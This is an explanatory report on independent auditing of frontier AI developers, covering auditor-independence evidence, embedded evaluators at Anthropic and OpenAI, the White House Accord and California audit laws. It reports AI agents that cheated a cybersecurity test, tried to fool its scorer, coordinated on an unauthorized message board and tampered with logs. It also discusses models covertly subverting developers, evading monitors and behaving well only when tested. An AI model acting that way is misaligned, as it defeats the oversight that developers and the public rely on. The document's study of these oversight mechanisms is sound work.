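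Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They call both dates uncertain, and because the dates depend on that investment, they are closer to targets than forecasts. Better technology alone would not be enough for AAL-3, because Brundage and colleagues would also require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

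### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, although the other rules looked strict. Audit teams needed fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

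Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a factory could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Taking the readings and analysing them in a laboratory often cost more than that, so some auditors had presumably not taken all the readings. The regulator considered the audit reports useless for enforcement and barely looked at them.

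The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They chose half at random for a new system with four parts:

- A random draw determined each factory's auditor, and the factory had to accept the result.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some readings at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of such a "back-check".
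- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the agencies repeated readings at a random sample of them too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the new readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks on average. Many of the false readings fell just under the legal limit. In 29% of all readings, the auditor reported a legal level when the true level was illegal. Since the total includes readings reported as violations, at least 29% of the passes must have been false. Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6% of all readings.

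Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Their reports varied with who had chosen and paid them and whether anyone might check their work.

The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system, and those with the highest readings made most of the cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so these had the most to lose from an honest report. An accurate audit of an AI developer might change much less if the company had not agreed to delay anything and no regulator would see the result.

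Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The back-checks were probably a strong deterrent to habitual cheating. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of being checked, and an auditor invents ten readings, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that the agency will check at least one of them.

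Pollution is well suited to this method because a second team can measure the same chimney. Some facts about AI safety can be checked similarly, because another team can rerun a capability test or look up whether a monitor was on. But nobody can back-check an opinion that a safety framework is adequate in the same way. Assigning auditors at random also works less well when there are few to choose from. And because there are few AI developers, losing one large client could hurt an AI auditor far more than losing one factory hurt an auditor in Gujarat, so the temptation to please the client may be stronger.

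### Familiar auditors and suppliers who pay

Clothing brands and other companies that buy from factories abroad often hire auditors to check working conditions there. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan where auditors had certified the working conditions weeks earlier. Some of the workers could not escape because exits were locked and windows were barred.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and when the team included someone who had audited that supplier before. They also reported fewer when the team was all male or had less experience or training.

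This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's on whether auditors missed violations, because Short and colleagues counted only the violations that auditors reported and had no second team to check how many there were. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest, and a returning auditor may find less because the factory fixed the earlier problems. But the finding on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment. Returning auditors could also plausibly miss more, since people who know a workplace tend to look where they found problems last time and may come to see things as its managers do.

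If an AI developer rotated auditors frequently, each new team might spend months learning systems that the old team already understood, and there are few teams to rotate. The developer could instead keep the same audit firm and change some of its staff, or have newcomers repeat part of the work. Gujarat's three-year limit also shows that rotation alone does not prevent false reports.

Training may be easier to improve. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), a summary of the supply-chain research, reported that auditors with more training in auditing found significantly more violations, while those with more formal education did not. *Code Contingencies* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found that suppliers improved working conditions more when the auditors were highly trained and the programme took a cooperative approach. An auditor of AI developers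 would need to know how to test a claim as well as how a model works, and could be effective without being hostile.

### The Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees do part of its certification work. At Boeing, these employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests while working for Boeing. According to Brundage and colleagues, the arrangement grew until Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

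In internal surveys, 39% of employees in this role said they felt undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who objected. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

The surveys do not prove that pressure on these employees caused the crashes, and no 737 MAX certified by the FAA alone exists for comparison. Brundage and colleagues also describe commercial aviation's overall safety record as exceptional. The case does show that a formal duty to the public did not free these employees from pressure by the company that paid them. An AI law that designated a developer's compliance officers as the government's representatives could put those officers in the same position.

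The FAA's own knowledge also mattered, because a regulator that delegates most of the technical work may lose the expertise to notice when the company does it badly. The same could happen to a board that accepts its internal auditors' conclusions for years without having anyone repeat a test.

### Rules for independence, and someone to enforce them

Brundage and colleagues propose barring an AI developer's lead auditor from owning shares in the developer and requiring everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms, and strict limits on audit firms selling other services to the developers they audit. Without such limits, an unwelcome audit finding can cost an auditor more than the audit fee. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and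 $27 million from consulting for it.

They also want auditors to avoid relying on any one client for a large share of their income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Such a limit may be unrealistic when only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, unless audit firms also find work elsewhere.

Other payers could include insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk fields, and a levy on the whole industry. Insurers have a direct interest in accurate findings, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence too thin to recommend one model, and call for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. The evidence from Gujarat gives some support to a central pool, but only in combination with assigned auditors and back-checks. Auditors paid from a pool would still have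 a reason to please the developer if it had chosen them.

Until the way auditors are paid changes, standard contracts could at least stop developers from shopping for an auditor who will accept narrow terms. For stronger enforcement, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The new body would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or revoke their credentials. An accreditation programme would certify basic competence and offer further qualifications in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity.

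The accounting board offers a model, but its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors following procedures mechanically and missing larger problems, even more than two decades after the reform. Inspectors can encourage this habit if they check only that the file is complete. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an overseer could have a second auditor, with equal access, repeat an audit. This would be the closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks, and it would catch an auditor who completed every form without running the test.

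### Leaks, expense, silence and a shortage of auditors

Outside reviewers may learn where a company's defences are weak and store that information carelessly. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. But they argue that banks and cloud providers already allow outside security reviews, and that a developer can limit each reviewer's access, record every file they open and keep the most sensitive files on its premises. A review may also uncover weaknesses that an attacker would otherwise have found. The precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it, so it makes sense to open the most sensitive systems only for claims that can't be checked another way.

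Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Large developers may find it harder to spare senior engineers' time than the money. Smaller companies have less of both, and some might abandon a product to avoid an audit.

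Employees may keep quiet with reviewers for the same reasons they avoid complaints channels, or because they hold shares that would lose value after a bad report. Confidentiality agreements add to the problem, particularly at OpenAI since it dismissed three safety researchers. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear statement of what staff may disclose. A written promise naming the reviewers and the permitted topics would protect employees better than general encouragement to be open. People sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

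Few people are qualified to do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably a few hundred people worldwide are employed full-time on outside safety evaluation of advanced AI. They propose training academic researchers, letting accounting firms hire specialists, and protecting auditors who act in good faith from lawsuits, because a small audit firm might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems. But training takes time, and if governments or customers demand more audits than competent people can perform, more audits will be done badly.

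### What an external auditor can accept from internal audit

Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance by itself. Homewood and colleagues see internal and external reviews as complements, and suggest that doing an internal review first can save the external reviewers time. External auditors then have to decide how much of the internal work to use, and are safest relying on work that they can easily check and that the company gains little by distorting.

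| Work by internal audit | How an external auditor could treat it | Fresh test needed |
|---|---|---|
| Description of how a process works | Accept as a starting point | Follow a few cases from start to finish |
| List of models and tasks | Do not rely on it until tested | Compare it with computing records and bills from another source |
| Verdicts on sampled cases | Accept in part | Repeat a random share without seeing the earlier verdicts |
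| Reading of an unclear rule | Note it | Decide independently what the rule requires |
| Tests that justified a release | Use the records to plan | Rerun important tests and attack the safeguards |
| Staff interviews | Use them to choose topics | Hold new interviews in private |
| Confirmation that staff fixed a fault | Accept for minor faults | Retest serious ones |

In the example of an internal audit that checked 60 of 40,000 logged tasks, suppose the internal auditors gave the wrong verdict in 6 of the 60 cases. If the external auditors repeat 10 cases chosen at random, they have about a 32% chance of missing all six errors. If they repeat 20, the chance falls to about 8%. Repeating 20 cases instead of all 60 saves two-thirds of the work and will probably still show whether the internal verdicts are reliable.

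Repeating cases that the internal auditors have already checked cannot reveal tasks that were never logged. External auditors should look for those tasks in computing records obtained directly from the engineers who run the machines or the company that rents them out. They should also find out whether the head of internal audit reports to the board, and whether managers narrowed the scope of the internal audit. If the external auditors repeat cases and find even one serious error that the internal auditors should have caught, they should stop relying on the internal auditors' remaining verdicts and test a new sample themselves.

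## What embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can and cannot see

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works temporarily inside a developer with access to non-public material. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic. Sam Altman then promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies had signed agreements by mid-November. Anthropic gives six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, while OpenAI has given four organizations narrower tasks and keeps more control than Anthropic does over whom they talk to.

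Until then, outsiders had mostly tested particular models, as they did for OpenAI with GPT-5. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who can follow a model through training and internal use is more likely to notice such a problem.

### What METR can use at Anthropic

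Anthropic announced METR's role on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's internal design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

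The exclusion of architecture matters for safety because how readable a model's reasoning is depends partly on its architecture. Before their dismissal, researchers at OpenAI had been arguing about whether a new design makes reasoning harder to read. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR would therefore have to know enough about a design to ask about it, and Anthropic would decide whether the question was important enough.

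Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove passages in narrow categories set in advance. METR can publicly object to a cut without revealing what was in it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

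Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August 2026 Risk Report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A favourable review from SecureBio should therefore reassure the public less than one from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. It also plans a middle tier, in which evaluators receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval.

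Accenture, a consulting company, was the first to join, on 18 September. Faculty, its AI business, will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess whether they act as intended and test their safeguards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Anthropic describes embedded evaluators as people who can "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". That amounts to a compliance review, although Anthropic said at the time that the details were "still being worked out".

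### Who counts as independent

Anthropic lists independence among its four requirements for evaluators, along with expertise, deep access and freedom to publish. It defines an independent evaluator as one that owns no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, set out a similar minimum standard in a public letter on 18 September. They wrote that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.

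Accenture is the harder case under either definition. Anthropic will fund its work directly, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but a smaller unit inside it could come to rely on Anthropic's money. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may not want to alarm them. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". The Gujarat experiment suggests that pooled money would help most if Anthropic also stopped choosing the evaluator.

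METR pays for its own work with donations. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so losing Anthropic's goodwill would probably hurt it less than it would hurt a small contractor. METR discloses in its *Featured Research* that it accepts free access to models and tokens (the units in which developers meter use of a model). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That addresses the objection about money, but evaluators who share friends and opinions with a company's staff might still judge them leniently.

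Anthropic and METR have barred METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets and may also make the embedded team less worried about harming colleagues' projects.

### OpenAI's four assignments

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of most of the tasks, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarizes all four:

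- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a separate test of the monitors.
- Transluce, a research lab, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps.
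- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Such work could make models safer, but it gives the public little assurance about OpenAI.

None of these assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the first assessments concern alignment and safeguards for models in training and internal use. METR could therefore find no serious misbehaviour in the largest training run even if OpenAI had skipped a review its framework required. It could also miss misbehaviour in a smaller run.

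The table compares the two arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, and architecture unless Anthropic approves | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
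| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Internal messages | Not among the stated exclusions | No access to Slack, according to a critic quoted by NPR |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports, covering methods, conclusions and limitations |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories | OpenAI may request cuts of confidential information, including evidence |
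| Reply to a redaction | METR can publicly dispute it | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions |

OpenAI's terms allow more access in some respects. Depending on the task, assessors may receive source code and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models, while METR needs special permission to see the architecture of Anthropic's. An assessor at OpenAI might learn more about a narrow technical question, but METR is better placed at Anthropic to discover a problem that nobody thought to include in the agreement.

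### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will assess four claims in two stages. In these claims, "subversion" means a model covertly acting against its developers' intentions. The table pairs each claim with evidence Apollo's access could supply and a way the claim might still be false.

| Claim | Possible evidence | How it might still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivize subversion | Training data, checkpoints and records of changes that staff made during training | The reward that encouraged it was in data that OpenAI did not select |
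| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | OpenAI's results and Apollo's own tests | The model recognizes a test and behaves well |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Staff used a model where no monitor was running |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Tests of whether monitors notice planted examples | The model can plan without writing its plan down |

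The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. Suppose a model attempted subversion twice, and a monitor has an independent chance *d* of catching each attempt. The chance that the monitor misses both is (1 − *d*)^2. If *d* is 90%, that chance is 1%, so a record with no alerts is good evidence that nothing happened. If *d* is 20%, the chance is 64%, and the same record is very weak evidence. Apollo would therefore have to establish how well the monitors work before it could conclude much from a lack of alerts.

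Like an internal auditor, Apollo would need a complete list of where employees used the models. It could check that list against computing records only if OpenAI gave it access to those records.

On 29 September Apollo Research called for "employee-equivalent access". On 1 October it argued that every developer has to support four such claims in a safety case, and that evaluators need persistent, deep access to verify them. It then accepted four months of access, with selected material and a list of approved staff. Apollo may reasonably have preferred limited access to none, but a favourable report in 2027 would rest on less access than Apollo had considered necessary.

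### When the evidence is something an employee said

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule would prevent the crudest censorship, but it is less useful when a fact is both embarrassing and commercially sensitive, as facts about a model's training often are. OpenAI could then cite confidentiality to justify a redaction it also wanted because the fact was embarrassing. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that the same information could be both important intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks.

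Apollo can say how a redaction affects its conclusions. For example, a reader might learn that Apollo doubts the claim about internal use and that OpenAI removed the main evidence. But the reader would still have to trust Apollo's judgement that the evidence was strong.

Apollo faces an extra condition on information from conversations with staff, which it can publish only if it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a monitor for a weekend. If Apollo has the monitor's logs, it can check the claim and publish the result. If the logs are not among the selected records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

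Such a rule is reasonable because the engineer may be mistaken or may be repeating someone else's story, and a signed confirmation is better evidence than an anonymous remark. But the rule gives OpenAI most control over the facts that are hardest to find in records, such as whether managers discouraged a test or staff routinely ignored an alert. A refusal is also ambiguous, since OpenAI might decline because the engineer was wrong, the fact is secret, or the fact would make the company look bad.

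The list of approved employees creates a similar difficulty. If someone outside the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so OpenAI learns who wanted to talk. An employee who fears retaliation will probably stay away. People on the list, though, know that the company has approved their talking to Apollo, an advantage that the three safety researchers dismissed in the autumn did not have.

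OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. Apollo could usefully publish how often OpenAI grants such requests.

### Six days with the Hugging Face records

An earlier investigation gives an idea of what evaluators can achieve with short access. After the Hugging Face attack, METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI to find out what its agents had done and why. They disclosed in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they spent six days on site in total. OpenAI first invited them for two days and then asked them back twice, according to Mother Jones.

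About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. To read all of it in six days, three people would each have had to read nearly 3,900 items a day. They instead gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they warned have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said he lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing and trying to achieve when they work together.

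These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the investigators found that the agents had developed a universal way to cheat on a cybersecurity test within four hours, and had then spent days trying to trick the program that scored it. A person can check a finding like that by reading the relevant messages. A finding that no agent had some other aim would be much weaker, because a reader cannot tell from an AI summary whether it left out an important message.

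The agents had also tried to tamper with logs. An evaluator who arrives weeks later depends on those logs, so the company has to protect them from its own models as well as from careless staff. METR argued in October that developers should treat their tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

OpenAI defined the period of the incident as 7 to 13 July. The investigators' published report goes back further, covering 26 June to 13 July, but they did not conduct a general search for similar behaviour. They were able to publish most of what mattered, and stated that OpenAI had made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they noted.

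Longer visits with a narrower question tested a control directly, so the evidence did not depend on what the company's staff remembered or admitted. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. These exercises could show that the monitors had weaknesses, but not how many remained.

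### What METR learned from Anthropic's unpublished evidence

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year before its embedded team arrived. For its review of a pilot report in October 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR tries to mark which conclusions in its reviews depend on evidence the public cannot see, so readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

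In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage (METR 2026). Anthropic supplied a revised version during the review. METR published reviews of both versions and an appendix on how the reviews differed, so anyone can compare its opinion before and after the revision.

In May, METR (2026) examined the argument in Anthropic's report about the risk from models that automate AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a draft of Anthropic's internal review of the report. The draft let METR compare its objections with those of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR issued an updated review that accounted for them. METR did not judge whether Anthropic had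 been right to keep the other material out of the report.

A reviewer can find an argument weak and still agree with its conclusion. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned Anthropic's methods in its October review of another section, on misalignment in high-stakes settings, but agreed that the risk was low. A company's compliance unit could do the same, but its readers would have more reason to suspect that it had softened the criticism.

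METR published its most revealing work at Anthropic on 5 November, after 11 weeks of study. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of test results, the rate had risen 1.9 times. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it included unreleased models, a correction that nobody outside the company could have made.

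Inside Anthropic, METR learned of informal Slack polls in which employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Readers could check little of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. "We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. The second concern is serious, since publishing the details might increase the risk METR was studying. METR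 acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

METR had 11 weeks for its investigation at Anthropic but could publish much less than it did after six days at OpenAI, where it could publish nearly everything important. McCandlish said the Anthropic study was separate from the embedded programme, so its redactions may not indicate how the programme will work.

The study also bears on Anthropic's compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed this threshold already, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and the policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. Without METR's figures,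 outsiders would have much less to compare that analysis with.

### The missing standard

OpenAI's critics mostly object that it promised more than it delivered. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none could read the company's Slack, where an evaluator might see what staff say when they are not preparing for an interview. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's commitment. Mother Jones criticized OpenAI's power to approve team members in many cases and to set different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the restrictions the article describes come from the announcements.

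Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs criticised Anthropic's programme in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Suzu Labs sells security services, but the investigation at OpenAI supports his point, since three capable people there could not read the records of one incident without help. The six at Anthropic will have to choose what to examine, and their reports will be easier to interpret if they list what they left out.

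OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. The industry has indeed not agreed on a standard, but two of OpenAI's own assessors had already published proposals it could have started from. Apollo had set out principles for public assessments of specific claims. In October, METR had asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

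METR had also proposed a way to assess the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. It wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including access to training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assignment would be "less expansive" than this proposal.

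Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds secrets from several developers would be an attractive target. This is a reason to keep files on the developer's premises and hardware, as Anthropic does with METR, but a weaker reason for the developer to choose which employees an evaluator may interview.

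## What laws and the White House Accord require, and what they accept as proof

Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves how outside evaluators may work inside their companies. Governments have started to set requirements too, but no American measure in force in December 2026 requires a developer to have an outsider check whether it follows its safety framework. California's SB 53 makes a developer's own framework legally binding. Six companies promised outside audits in the White House Accord, but they face no legal penalty for skipping the audits. Under SB 53, having a compliance unit does not prove compliance, although a company could use the unit's work to defend what it told the public.

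### The Accord's four layers

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text, most of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), sets out four layers of controls and audits:

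- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team ensures that the controls operate as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that problems get fixed.

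The internal team could be a compliance team or an internal audit team. Team members who have repaired a faulty monitor can't audit it independently under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards. A company could avoid this by having engineers repair the monitor and the team retest it, but the Accord leaves that choice to the company.

"Operating as intended" is also a weak test, because the company decides what it intends. Before the Hugging Face attack, an auditor could have found OpenAI's monitoring working as intended, even though it did not cover the evaluation where the attack began. None of the four layers mentions a safety framework, so the auditor would not have to check whether the company complies with its own. The promise that models will not hack other systems is easier to test, because a single break-in shows the company failed to keep it.

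*Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) points out that the Accord has no legal force and says only that companies "should" put the layers in place. Trump called it "morally binding". According to The National Law Review, no federal agency supervises the Accord, and companies do not have to publish the audit reports. If an audit found that half the controls had failed, a board committee could therefore see that result while customers were told only that an independent audit had taken place.

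CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on dates. Each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance with the Accord by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have standards to audit against.

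### Who may call themselves an independent auditor

The signatories have no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it may have helped to design. To prevent this, she wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, use defined criteria and submit their work to independent review.

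Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assurance, so strict qualifications could bring it business and exclude cheaper rivals. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor makes a similar case, arguing that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut. Bill Wright, an executive at the data storage company Everpure, told MeriTalk in *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* that auditors need records of how models changed and what they did after deployment. He added that organizations should keep locked-down copies of those records, which is good advice but could also bring Everpure business.

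The critics have commercial interests, but the National Law Review lists the same omissions, including auditors' qualifications, independence and methods. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, had also said that certification of AI auditors needed development.

California has begun to fill this gap with SB 813, a law on independent verification organizations that became chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A state agency must certify such organizations by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The companies that signed the Accord have therefore agreed to hire auditors a year before California's deadline for certifying any.

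An analysis for the California State Assembly, written before the final amendments, described two kinds of audit under SB 813. An auditor could check whether an AI system complies with state law, which is a compliance review, or assess it against an "advanced safety standard". The second kind could come closer to an adequacy review if the standard is demanding and someone other than the audited company writes it.

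Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. These two laws help a buyer find a competent auditor, but SB 53 does not require a developer to hire one.

A rule on auditor independence will be hard to write. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, and the model that read the records came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A rule that treated free credits as payment might have prevented the investigation, but ignoring them would let a developer decide how much an auditor can read. Regulators could require disclosure of such credits or pay for them from a common fund.

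### A company's own framework becomes law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

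The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including reviewing safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, having outsiders assess risks and safeguards, and setting up internal governance to ensure that staff carry out these processes. Legislators did not specify an audit team, a compliance officer or a reporting line to the board. A developer could describe almost any arrangement, but it has to follow the one it publishes.

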